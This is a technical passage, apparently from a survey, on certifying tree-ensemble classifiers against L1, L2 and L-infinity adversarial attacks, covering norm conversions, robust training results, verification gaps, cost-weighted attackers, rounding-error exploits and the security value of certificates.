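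For L1, deeper trees can be certified without random error. Levine and Feizi scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and pick a random splitting point for it between 0 and $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. They then replace the feature's value with the midpoint of the part of the range that contains it. An attack has an effect only if a splitting point falls between a feature's old and new values. The probability of this is at most $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$, so the L1 formula from the start of this section still applies.

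This bound holds even if the splitting points depend on each other, so a single random number can determine all of them. If every feature has 256 evenly spaced levels, as in an image, and $\lambda = 1$, there are only 510 cases, and running the model on all of them gives $p$ exactly. The method works with any base model, so it could give exact L1 certificates for boosted trees on data with coarse steps. But Levine and Feizi tested it only on images, and the trees would have to learn from these coarse midpoints.

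There seems to have been little or no work on smoothing boosted trees in 2025 and 2026, even though sampling has been available for them since 2019. Most recent work on smoothing is on other models, even for tasks where boosted trees are common. For instance, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths an intrusion detector based on a language model. Its tests use XGBoost only as a stand-in for generating attacks.

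## Does an L-infinity certificate protect against L1 and L2 attackers?

An L-infinity certificate protects against L1 and L2 attackers limited to the same radius. For example, a certificate for an L-infinity radius of 0.3 also rules out every L1 and L2 attack of size 0.3 or less. But L1 and L2 attackers may be able to make larger changes to the input than any useful L-infinity certificate could cover, and a model trained against L-infinity attacks can fail almost completely against these larger L1 and L2 attacks.

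### Equal radii

For any change $\delta$,

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The second holds because squaring the sum on the right gives the same squares plus products that are never negative. At equal radius, the L1 ball therefore lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L-infinity ball. With two features, these balls are a diamond, a disc and a square, respectively.

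An L-infinity certificate also holds against L1 and L2 attackers with the same radius because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the lowest score these attackers can reach is never below the lowest score an L-infinity attacker can reach. For example, Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to recognise all ten handwritten digits, with a provable error of 12.5% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, so their error against L1 and L2 attackers with a radius of 0.3 is also at most 12.5%.

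L1 and L2 attackers are therefore weaker at equal radius, even though the worst they can do is harder to compute exactly for stumps. The same is true of the knapsack problem from the second section, where a limit on the total weight allows a smaller haul than the same limit on each item, but makes the best haul harder to find.

A verifier can therefore save time by running the L-infinity check first and a proper L1 check only on the inputs that fail it. Calzavara and colleagues trained a large-spread forest of 25 trees on handwritten 2s and 6s, with an accuracy of 97%. At a radius of 0.015, its certified accuracy was 83% in L-infinity, 88% in L2 and 93% in L1. The L-infinity check would certify 83% of the images. Another 14% are classified correctly but would need the L1 check, and most of those are safe against L1 attacks.

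### What the shortcut loses

Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_\infty$ be the sizes of the smallest evading changes in the three norms, and suppose that the smallest L-infinity attack changes $k$ features. None of these changes exceeds $r_\infty$, so

$$r_\infty \le r_1 \le k\,r_\infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_\infty \le r_2 \le \sqrt{k}\,r_\infty.$$

If the attack changes a single feature, the shortcut does not underestimate the safe radius. In the example with three stumps, the attack changes two features by 0.5 each, so the L-infinity check certifies only radii below 0.5, although the true limits are 1.0 in L1 and 0.707 in L2. The underestimate is greater on real images. For the ordinary ensemble of 1,000 trees in the fourth section, the average L-infinity distance was only about 11% of the average L1 distance and 36% of the average L2 distance.

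The range of the features also limits the shortcut. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, an L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.5 can set all of them to 0.5, whatever the original input was. Two images with different labels can then become the same uniform grey, and the model has to misclassify at least one of them, so no model can have certificates at this radius for inputs from both classes. At a radius of 1.0, the attacker can replace the input with any other, so only a model that gives every input the same label could have a certificate.

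An L1 radius of 1.0 is much more modest. It lets an attacker turn one black pixel white or change ten pixels by 0.1 each. The shortcut cannot give a useful certificate even against this attacker.

### Converting in the other direction

An L1 or L2 certificate also covers L-infinity attackers, but only up to a radius that shrinks as the number of features $d$ grows. If each of $d$ changes is at most $\varepsilon/d$, their sum is at most $\varepsilon$. The same reasoning with squares gives $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ for L2. This table shows the radius up to which a certificate for radius $\varepsilon$ covers each attacker:

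| Certificate | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ | $\varepsilon/d$ |
| L2 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ |
| L-infinity | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

For a 784-pixel image, an L1 certificate at radius 1.0 covers L-infinity attacks only up to radius 0.0013, about a third of a grey level. An L2 certificate at the same radius covers them up to 0.036, or nine grey levels.

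Only the features that the model tests count towards $d$, because changing the others has no effect. An ensemble of 20 stumps tests at most 20 features, so an L1 certificate at radius 1.0 covers L-infinity attackers up to a radius of at least 0.05. Checking L-infinity robustness directly can give a much stronger result. Wang and colleagues trained a 20-stump ensemble on breast cancer data and certified 64% of records at an L1 radius of 1.0. The conversion certifies the same 64% at an L-infinity radius of 0.05, while a direct check certified 82% at 0.3.

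### Training stumps for a chosen norm

Since conversion loses so much, a defender who expects L1 or L2 attacks has reason to train for them. Wang and colleagues build on the L-infinity training method of Andriushchenko and Hein. Ordinary boosting chooses each new stump's feature, threshold and two leaf scores to minimise a loss such as $e^{-yF(x)}$, summed over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1). Robust boosting replaces $yF(x)$ with the lowest value an attacker can give it. For stumps under L-infinity, this value is easy to compute exactly. For L1 and L2, Wang and colleagues use the lower bound from their dynamic program.

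The choice of norm affects which stumps are worth adding during training. Suppose an example with the label +1 has a score of 2, and an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can lower the score by 1.5 by changing the first feature by 0.4. The lowest score is then 0.5 under either norm, for a loss of 0.61. A candidate stump on the second feature would add 1 to the score, or subtract 1 if the attacker changes that feature by 0.3. An L-infinity attacker can make both changes and lower the score to −0.5, so adding the stump raises the loss to 1.65. An L1 attacker can make only one, because the two changes total 0.7, so the lowest score rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.37.

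Wang and colleagues evaluate a candidate threshold by filling in the table for all the other features first and adding the candidate's feature last. The attacked example falls on one side of the threshold or the other, so its loss is the larger of two convex functions of the leaf scores and is therefore convex. Training then alternates between computing the left leaf's score with an exact formula and finding the difference between the two leaves' scores by bisection. After trying every feature and threshold, it keeps the stump with the lowest total loss.

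The radius has to start small and grow as training adds stumps. Wang and colleagues found that with a large radius from the start, the early stumps allow too much change, which makes it harder for later stumps to use the shared budget. In the extreme case of an L1 radius of 1.0 on features between 0 and 1, the attacker can push any example across the first stump's threshold, so the best first stump gives the same score on both sides. The attacker has to choose between stumps only when there are stumps on several features.

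### Training deeper trees

In a tree, an attacker uses up part of the budget on the way to a leaf. Let $E$ be the set of tests on the path to a node where a training example $x$ has to cross the threshold. If test $t$ compares feature $j_t$ with threshold $b_t$, the budget left at the node is

$$\varepsilon(x) = \Big(\varepsilon^p - \sum_{t \in E} |x_{j_t} - b_t|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For example, if crossing the root's threshold takes a change of 0.6 and the radius is 1.0, the attacker has 0.4 left under L1 and 0.8 under L2. Under L-infinity, the attacker still has the full 1.0 for every other feature. Wang and colleagues let each path test a feature only once, so the formula never subtracts the same change twice. They train each node on all examples that can reach it within the budget, and increase the radius with depth.

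When a model has several trees, the training bound adds up the lowest score from each earlier tree separately. This assumes the attacker can reuse the budget on every tree, so training accounts for the shared budget within a tree but not between trees. Wang and colleagues call this bound relatively loose, but chose it because tighter ones take too long to compute during training.

### Results for L1 and L2

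Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training, L-infinity training and training for the attacker's norm. In each pair of numbers in the next two tables, the first is the error on unaltered inputs and the second is the verified error at the L1 or L2 radius. The stump models have 20 or 40 stumps, and the tree models have three to five trees of depth 5.

| Task and model | L-infinity training radius | L1 radius | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L1 training |
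|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer, stumps | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.73%, 95.62% | 4.37%, 99.27% | 1.46%, 35.77% |
| diabetes, stumps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 21.43%, 37.66% | 29.2%, 35.06% | 27.27%, 31.82% |
| images of shoes, stumps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.60%, 69.85% | 7.50%, 10.45% | 7.10%, 10.35% |
| images of shoes, stumps | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.05%, 87.5% | 9.25%, 57.05% | 12.40%, 32.20% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s, stumps | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.23%, 58.76% | 1.68%, 3.30% | 1.28%, 2.81% |
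| handwritten 1s and 5s, stumps | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.59%, 66.01% | 1.33%, 17.46% | 4.49%, 16.23% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, stumps | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.17%, 92.46% | 4.52%, 9.64% | 3.71%, 8.24% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, stumps | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.81%, 99.49% | 3.91%, 44.22% | 7.73%, 33.46% |
| breast cancer, trees | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.73%, 99.26% | 0.73%, 99.63% | 9.56%, 47.05% |
| images of shoes, trees | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.65%, 99.85% | 7.85%, 89.54% | 18.71%, 65.18% |
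| handwritten 1s and 5s, trees | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64%, 97.38% | 0.64%, 64.11% | 4.59%, 36.23% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, trees | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.12%, 100% | 1.96%, 52.33% | 7.64%, 39.67% |

When the two radii are equal, L1 training lowers the verified error by only 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points compared with L-infinity training. This small difference is consistent with the L-infinity ball containing the L1 ball of the same radius, since the L-infinity model already guards against every L1 attack of that size. L1 training also gives a slightly lower error on unaltered inputs in all four cases, probably because it doesn't guard against attacks that exceed the L1 budget.

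L-infinity training can be useless against L1 attacks at larger radii. On the breast cancer data, the stumps trained for L-infinity have a verified error of 10.94% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, but 99.27% at an L1 radius of 1.0, which is worse than with ordinary training. L1 training reduces the error at that L1 radius to 35.77%.

The gain in verified robustness isn't always worth the lost accuracy. For stumps that classify 1s and 5s, L1 training at radius 1.0 lowers the verified error by 1.2 points but raises the ordinary error by 3.2.

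*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) summarises these experiments as showing that L-infinity and L1 training mostly work similarly, with L1 training better in a few cases. That summary is fair for equal radii, but not for most of the larger radii.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to L-infinity training, because Wang and colleagues report only one L-infinity training radius for each L1 radius. The training radius can differ from the verification radius, and Gerlach and colleagues, for instance, tune it along with the model's other settings. An L-infinity radius chosen for its L1 results might have narrowed the gap.

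The L2 results, rounded to one decimal place, show a similar pattern, with larger losses of accuracy:

| Task and model | L-infinity training radius | L2 radius | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer, stumps | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7%, 97.1% | 4.4%, 99.3% | 8.8%, 39.4% |
| images of shoes, stumps | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.1%, 69.9% | 9.3%, 81.1% | 14.6%, 49.6% |
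| handwritten 1s and 5s, stumps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6%, 67.1% | 1.3%, 66.5% | 4.4%, 36.6% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, stumps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.8%, 97.7% | 3.9%, 85.5% | 13.7%, 77.0% |
| breast cancer, trees | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5%, 97.1% | 1.5%, 97.8% | 12.5%, 55.9% |
| images of shoes, trees | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.1%, 99.4% | 7.7%, 93.5% | 17.4%, 68.2% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s, trees | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4%, 100% | 2.1%, 97.7% | 23.3%, 50.5% |
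| handwritten 2s and 6s, trees | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.8%, 100% | 3.1%, 100% | 19.8%, 93.6% |

Three of the verified errors for ordinary stumps (69.85%, 67.09% and 97.74% before rounding) exactly match L-infinity errors that the paper reports for other models, so they may be copying mistakes. The comparison between L-infinity and L2 training doesn't depend on them.

Some of the trees' accuracy loss may come from having less training data. To save time, Wang and colleagues trained the image models on 5,000 images for L1 and 1,000 for L2.

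Many of these models have a higher verified error than a model that always gives the same label. On 2s and 6s, always giving the more common label has a verified error of about 49% in every norm, compared with 77% for the L2-trained stumps and almost 94% for the L2-trained trees. The same may be true of the breast cancer stumps. In a test by Horváth and colleagues, a model that gave nearly every breast cancer record the same label was right on about 25.5% of them. Always giving the other label would therefore have a verified error of about 25.5%, compared with 35.77% for the L1-trained stumps. This assumes that the two papers used the same test records, which seems likely because both sets of percentages fit a test set of 137. The fall from 99.27% to 35.77% is strong evidence that L-infinity training fails at this L1 radius, but it doesn't show that the L1-trained model is good.

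### Side effects of hardening against L0 attacks

Training against one kind of attack can also make a model weaker against others. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees against L0 attacks in 2016, the trees became easier to evade with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

In each boosting round, a greedy search altered every training image one pixel at a time, always making the change that most worsened the current model's prediction. The researchers set the limit at 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, which they judged too few to make a 2 look like a 6. The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original, so the side effect did not show up in test accuracy.

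An L0 certificate for 28 pixels does not cover L1, L2 or L-infinity attackers at any radius, because they can change 29 pixels by a tiny amount. In the other direction, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L1 certificate would need a radius of 28, and an L2 certificate a radius of 5.3, to cover an attacker who can change any 28 pixels.

Kantchelian and colleagues do not explain why robustness fell in the other norms. One possible reason is that an L0 attacker uses the same budget to cross a threshold whether the threshold is 0.01 or 0.9 away. Training against this attacker would spread a model's decision over many pixels, but would not necessarily keep its thresholds far from typical pixel values. Attackers in the other norms could then cross many thresholds with small changes. The evidence comes from one hardened model and 100 test images, so the side effect may not be general.

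### Training against several norms together

If an attacker can choose between an L-infinity and an L1 budget, verifying the model takes two checks, one for each budget, and an input is safe if it passes both. The share of inputs that fail at least one check is called the union error. It is at least the higher of the two verified errors and at most their sum minus the ordinary error, which is subtracted because misclassified inputs count toward both.

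Wang and colleagues report both verified errors for their stumps, which gives these ranges for the union error:

| Task | L-infinity and L1 radius | L-infinity training | L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 0.3, 1.0 | 99.3–100% | 35.8–51.8% |
| images of shoes | 0.2, 0.5 | 57.1–67.1% | 32.2–47.4% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3, 1.0 | 17.5–19.7% | 16.2–23.3% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3, 1.0 | 44.2–49.0% | 33.5–41.0% |

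On three of the four tasks, L1 training protects better than L-infinity training against the combined attacker, even at the worst end of its range, although its errors against the L-infinity attacker alone are 7 to 8 points higher. These ranges assume that the L1 and L-infinity results describe the same models, but an inconsistency in the paper raises some doubt about that.

Neither method trains for both norms at once. For neural networks, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes three ways to train for L2 and L-infinity together. It splits the union error into the error in one norm plus the added error from inputs that fail only in the other. The trade-off between the norms is mildest when the same inputs fail in both.

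Tree ensembles seem to have no comparable method. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues tuned separate large-spread boosted models for L-infinity, L0 and L1. The earlier work on large-spread forests certified each model in three norms, but used the same radius for all three, so the L-infinity certificate already implies the other two.

For stumps, the method of Wang and colleagues should extend to several norms fairly easily. Training could compute the lowest score for each norm and use the worst of them in the loss, which would still be convex in the leaf scores. The formula for the left leaf would still apply. The main extra work would be computing one bound per norm.

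For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker's total cost, which amounts to an L1 budget with a weight for each change. They found no method that could train trees for this budget, so they trained a neural network to resist such attacks instead. The network's first layer turns each category into a vector of numbers, and they used these vectors as input for ordinary boosted trees and random forests. This makes the trees more robust without any robust training of their own. However, Kireev and colleagues measured this robustness with an attack, so the method does not provide a certificate.

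## What do existing L1 and L2 certificates leave unproved?

For many inputs to large tree ensembles, existing verifiers and attacks neither prove L1 or L2 robustness nor find an adversarial example. Even a complete proof covers only one input, and whether it holds in practice depends on how the features are scaled, how hard each feature is for an attacker to change, and how the computer rounds numbers.

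### The verification gap

The verification gap is the share of test inputs that are neither proved safe nor successfully attacked. Misclassified inputs count as attacked, since the attacker doesn't have to change them. In the first section's example of 20 test inputs, 5 were misclassified or attacked and 12 were proved safe, so the gap is the remaining 3, or 15%. One of these is safe and two are vulnerable, but neither the verifier nor the attack can establish which. The gap is also the difference between the verifier's error of 40% and the attack's error of 25%.

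Whether an input's robustness is undecided depends on the radius. If a verifier proves an input safe below 0.2 and an attack finds an evading change of size 0.5, only the radii between 0.2 and 0.5 are undecided.

Papers on L1 and L2 attacks seldom report this gap. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues come close by reporting a certified accuracy of 82% to 92% for an ordinary model of handwritten 2s and 6s at an L1 radius of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues instead report the average size of the changes their attack found and the average distance the clique method proved. This table divides the attack average by the proved average, so a value of 1 would mean the bounds meet.

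| Model | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| engine misfires, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, ordinary training | 14 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, robust training | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| ten handwritten digits, ordinary training | 26 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| ten types of clothing, ordinary training | 20 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Robust training nearly closes the range in L-infinity, but in L1 the two bounds are still a factor of seven apart.

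### An attack that searches over leaves

The upper bounds come from LT-Attack, the search from the fourth section that starts from a misclassified input and moves closer to the original one leaf at a time. It skips combinations of leaves that no input can reach, and it stops when no single leaf change brings it closer while keeping the input misclassified. The search uses the norm only to measure distance, so it works in L1, L2 and L-infinity.

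The search can skip most trees at each step. It can only get closer to the original input by moving some feature back towards its original value, so only the trees whose current leaf blocks such a move are relevant. For the ten digits, about 125 of the 400 trees were relevant at a time. They gave about 370 possible leaf changes per step, and the search took about 160 steps.

The example with three stumps shows how this search can miss the smallest attack. Suppose its current attack crosses the first and second thresholds, for an L1 distance of 1.1. Undoing either crossing restores the correct label, and also crossing the third threshold increases the distance to 1.6, so the search stops. The best attack crosses the second and third thresholds, at a distance of 1.0, but reaching it requires changing two leaves at once. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 20 misclassified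 inputs and making random jumps when the search gets stuck.

Other attacks do far worse. On the ordinary model of 2s and 6s, where the exact L1 distance averages 0.568, LT-Attack found changes averaging 0.783. Cube, an attack designed for L-infinity, averaged 3.73, and SignOPT, which sees only the predicted labels, averaged 35.4. Using only SignOPT would overestimate the model's L1 robustness by a factor of 62. Rajhans and Khawarev found that the ZOO attack similarly overestimates robustness in L-infinity.

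### The largest models with L1 or L2 results

The first five rows of this table give exact distances from the MILP method, and the others give certified accuracies.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Task | Norms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boosted | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, L2, L-infinity | Zhang and colleagues |
| boosted | 400 for two of ten classes | 8 | 784 | ten handwritten digits | L1, L2, L-infinity | Zhang and colleagues |
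| boosted | 300 | 8 | 28 | particle physics | L1, L2, L-infinity | Zhang and colleagues |
| boosted | 150 | up to 24 | 25 | spam links on Twitter | L1, L2 | Chen and colleagues |
| random forest | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | handwritten 2s and 6s | L2, L-infinity | Zhang and colleagues |
| large-spread, voting | 101 | 6 | 784 | handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, L2, L-infinity | Calzavara and colleagues |
| large-spread, boosted | 101 | up to 64 leaves | 784 | handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, L2, L-infinity | Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues |
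| boosted, trained for L1 or L2 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 784 | handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, L2 | Wang and colleagues |

The largest models therefore have exact results only for samples of inputs. Zhang and colleagues computed L1 distances for 50 test inputs per model. If 40 of those 50 were safe at some radius, the share of all inputs that are safe at that radius could plausibly be between 67% and 89%.

L2 has had less attention than L1. Wang and colleagues compared their fast verifiers with exact answers only in L1, and results for the large-spread boosted models cover radii up to 0.15 in L1 but only up to 0.015 in L2. Random forests are a partial exception, since Zhang and colleagues tested their forests in L2 and L-infinity but not in L1.

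Results for more than two classes are even rarer. A certificate for ten digits has to show that the original class scores higher than each of the nine others, which takes nine two-class checks, each with the attacker's full budget. Zhang and colleagues give L1 and L2 distances for three multi-class tasks (digits, clothing and forest cover), but none of the models was trained for those norms. The L1- and L2-trained models, the large-spread models and the smoothed stumps all handle only two classes.

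### Age, income and the unit of change

L1 and L2 budgets combine changes to different features, so the features need a common unit. Suppose a credit model uses age, which ranges from 20 to 80, and income, which ranges from $0 to $300,000. In raw units, an L1 radius of 1 allows a change of one year or one dollar. If we rescale both features to run from 0 to 1, an L1 radius of 0.1 allows a change of 6 years, $30,000, or a mixture such as 3 years and $15,000. If we instead divide by standard deviations of, say, 15 years and $50,000, the same radius allows only 1.5 years or $5,000.

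Rescaling also changes L-infinity budgets, but each feature keeps its own limit. Under L1, the scale also determines how much change in one feature can be traded for change in another. A one-year change uses as much of the budget as a $5,000 change in income under the first rescaling, and about $3,300 under the second. Dividing by the range is especially sensitive to outliers. One customer with an income of $3 million would stretch the income range tenfold, and a radius of 0.1 would allow a change of $300,000.

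The choice of units doesn't affect an ordinary tree's predictions, because its thresholds can be rescaled along with the features. A defender can therefore train the model before choosing the units for the verifier. Large-spread training and randomized smoothing don't allow this, because large-spread training's gaps between thresholds and randomized smoothing's amount of noise already depend on the units.

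Comparing radii across papers also makes little sense without checking how each paper scales its features. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, scale features from 0 to 1, while Rajhans and Khawarev use standard deviations.

### Attackers with unequal costs

Even sensible units can't represent a feature that is easy to raise but hard to lower. Chen and colleagues therefore give each feature two weights:

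$$\text{cost}(\delta) = \sum_j \left( w_j^{+} \max(\delta_j, 0) + w_j^{-} \max(-\delta_j, 0) \right).$$

The weights for 25 features of spam links on Twitter depend on which of four cost categories each direction of change falls into. For example, lowering an account's tweet count has a negligible cost, but raising it has a medium cost because a very active account attracts suspicion. Lowering the average number of domains per landing-page address has a high cost because the spammer would need more servers from hosting companies that tolerate abuse. In one set of weights, a unit of change costs 1, 2 or 4 in the three lower categories, and the attacker can't make changes in the highest.

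With these weights, the average cost of evasion, as measured by the MILP method, was 0.010 for an ordinary model and 0.106 for the best model trained for such costs. Some of this 10.6-fold difference may reflect model size, since the ordinary model had only 30 trees and the cost-aware model had 150 deeper ones. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same size trained for L-infinity, which had an average evasion cost of 0.080. Both larger models were about 96.5% accurate, but the cost-aware model had a lower false alarm rate, at 4.1% compared with 5.5%. In plain L1, the cost-aware model was slightly easier to evade than the L-infinity model, so its advantage depends on getting the costs right.

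Most of the verifiers that support L1 can also handle such costs, at least with small changes:

| Verifier | Support for a total cost with two weights per feature |
|---|---|
| MILP | yes, because each threshold has its own weight |
| Table method for stumps | yes, with costs instead of distances |
| Extended clique method | yes, with the cost of reaching each merged box |
| CARVE and CARVE-GBM | yes, if the gaps between thresholds exceed the furthest move up plus the furthest move down |
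| VoTE and Veritas | with a user-written checker or constraint |
| TreeCert | approximately, and only for single trees |
| Original clique method and Silva | no, only a separate limit for each feature and direction |
| Randomized smoothing | one weight per feature, so the defender has to use the cheaper direction |

Summing costs over features can still overestimate the cost of an attack. Renting one server might change several of the Twitter features at once, but the sum would include a separate cost for each change. The certificate could then fail to cover an attack that the spammer can afford.

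### Rounding errors

A proof about real numbers can fail on a computer, for example when an input lies exactly on a threshold. Zhang and colleagues' trees send such inputs left, while Chen and colleagues' trees send them right. A verifier that uses the wrong rule follows these inputs to the wrong leaf. Few ordinary inputs should lie on a threshold when training places thresholds halfway between neighbouring data values, as Chen and colleagues' algorithm does, but an attacker can deliberately choose one that does.

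Rounding can also push an input across a split threshold. Suppose a tree sends an input left when a feature is at most 0.3, and an attacker may add 0.2 to that feature, whose value is 0.1. In exact arithmetic, the sum is 0.3 and the input goes left, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum is slightly above the stored value of 0.3 and the input goes right.

A MILP can't express "strictly greater than", so it must either treat a feature that reaches a threshold as having crossed it or require the feature to pass the threshold by a small margin, called a guard value. When crossing requires passing the threshold, the first option can only make attacks look slightly easier than they are, but a guard value can make them look harder. With a guard value of 0.0001, an attack that crosses thresholds on ten features can look up to 0.001 larger in L1. That excess is negligible for images,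 where one grey level is about 0.004, but the smallest L1 attack on the web spam model of Zhang and colleagues averages only 0.004. To keep the certificate sound, the verifier would have to subtract the possible excess from the radius.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that attackers can exploit rounding errors in L2 certificates for other kinds of models. For linear classifiers, they computed the certified radius, moved the input almost that far towards the boundary and tried many neighbouring floating-point values. On images of handwritten digits, this attack succeeded for up to 23% of inputs, though in theory it should never succeed. Most of the successes depended on rounding in the measured size of the change to the input. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

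They also tested neural networks with Gurobi, the solver that Zhang and colleagues used for trees. For one ordinary network, they found evading changes for 9,671 images, then used the verifier to check whether each image was safe at a radius equal to the size of its change. It wrongly certified 1,531 of them, or 16%. Attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded on up to 21% of images, although the method is supposed to fail at most 0.1% of the time.

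Subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. With feature values in the billions, Jin and colleagues produced errors as large as 1,000. They solve this with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and always rounds outward. When they used it, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

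There seems to be no published attack that exploits rounding errors in a tree certificate. Trees should be less exposed to these errors in one respect, since comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. But the model still rounds when it adds up leaf scores, and the verifier rounds when it adds up distances. A careful verifier would round distances down and allow for the largest possible error in the score. This should take little extra time, because the distances and scores are mostly simple sums.

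### Guarantees for all inputs

A certificate covers one input and everything within a given radius of it. If a verifier proves 95% of test records safe, a similar share of new records is probably safe, as long as they resemble the test data. But a defender who wants a guarantee for a particular new record has to run the verifier on it. The same applies to the Twitter score limits in the fifth section.

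No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input, because some inputs lie right next to a boundary between labels. A guarantee for all inputs must therefore be for a weaker property. Work from 2025 and 2026 weakens the property by restricting which features may change or by checking only for certain suspicious patterns.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive a model is to a chosen set of features, such as age or gender. A model is sensitive to these features if two inputs that differ only in them get very different scores. The paper's tool, XCount, divides the input space into boxes at the model's thresholds and estimates how many boxes contain an input from such a pair. In the paper's example, two trees create nine boxes, and two of these differ only in the chosen feature but have scores of −15 and 70. If the scores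 must differ by more than 80, the count is two.

XCount limits how many thresholds a change to the input can cross. This is an L1 budget if we replace each feature's value with the number of thresholds below it. In the experiments, however, the limit was one threshold, so features never had to share the budget. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 cases within half an hour each, while the best alternative solved 721. The count gives every box the same weight, even if no real person falls into it.

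Finding one sensitive pair is easier than counting boxes. According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, an earlier sensitivity verifier handled ensembles of 800 trees. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) introduces BoxQTE as the first method for tree ensembles that measures both fairness and robustness over all inputs while accounting for the model's confidence.

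Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for places where the output jumps back and forth as a single feature increases. For example, an admissions model has a glitch if, among students who differ only in their grade, it rejects one with 8.6, accepts one with 8.65 and rejects one with 8.7. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their MILP-based tool still searched most of the models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, in about 90 minutes or less. In a breast cancer model, it found a tiny range of one cell measurement where the predicted risk suddenly dropped and then rose again, and three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

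A failed robustness check doesn't always mean the model is at fault. Chandra and colleagues found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test inputs for an engine-misfire model. In 35 cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change in prediction was expected. In 137 cases the nearby labels agreed, and in 86 there were too few nearby examples to judge.

A glitch changes only one feature, so its size is the same in L1, L2 and L-infinity. Nobody seems to have published a guarantee for all inputs under an L1 or L2 budget shared among numerical features. The MILP method could in principle search for two inputs with different labels, but it would then have to consider $(K+1)^2$ pairs of intervals for a feature with $K$ thresholds, instead of $K+1$ intervals when one input is fixed.

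### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position*, the 2025 paper on the gap between certificates and real security, argues that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right, so an input that an attacker has already altered can also have one. The paper also warns that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that users who trust a "guarantee" may neglect other defences.

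The best reply builds on the paper's concession that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the label. The same guarantee covers a record that may already have been altered. Suppose the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.5, and the defender receives a record with a certificate for radius 0.5. The original record is at most 0.5 away, so it must have the same label, and any attack didn't change the prediction. A successful evasion can have a certificate only for a radius smaller than the change that produced it. The defender can therefore reject or review any record without a certificate for the attacker's full budget.

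If the attacker's weights for raising and lowering a feature differ, the defender has to swap them when searching from the received record back to the original. Suppose raising the feature has the lower weight. The attacker may have raised it, so the search has to lower it, and a verifier that applied the attacker's higher weight to that decrease could miss the original record.

An attacker who has a copy of a tree model can already use the MILP method to find the smallest evasion. Certificates mainly give new information to attackers without a copy, and showing certificates only to trusted users, as the paper advises, would limit that.

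A certificate does not help if the original prediction was wrong or the attacker exceeds the budget. The second problem is serious for ordinary tree models because very small L1 changes can evade them. For the 1,000-tree model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the smallest evading change is on average little more than half the L1 size of turning one pixel from black to white. No verifier could therefore certify that model on a typical image against an attacker whose L1 budget allows one pixel to be turned from black to white.
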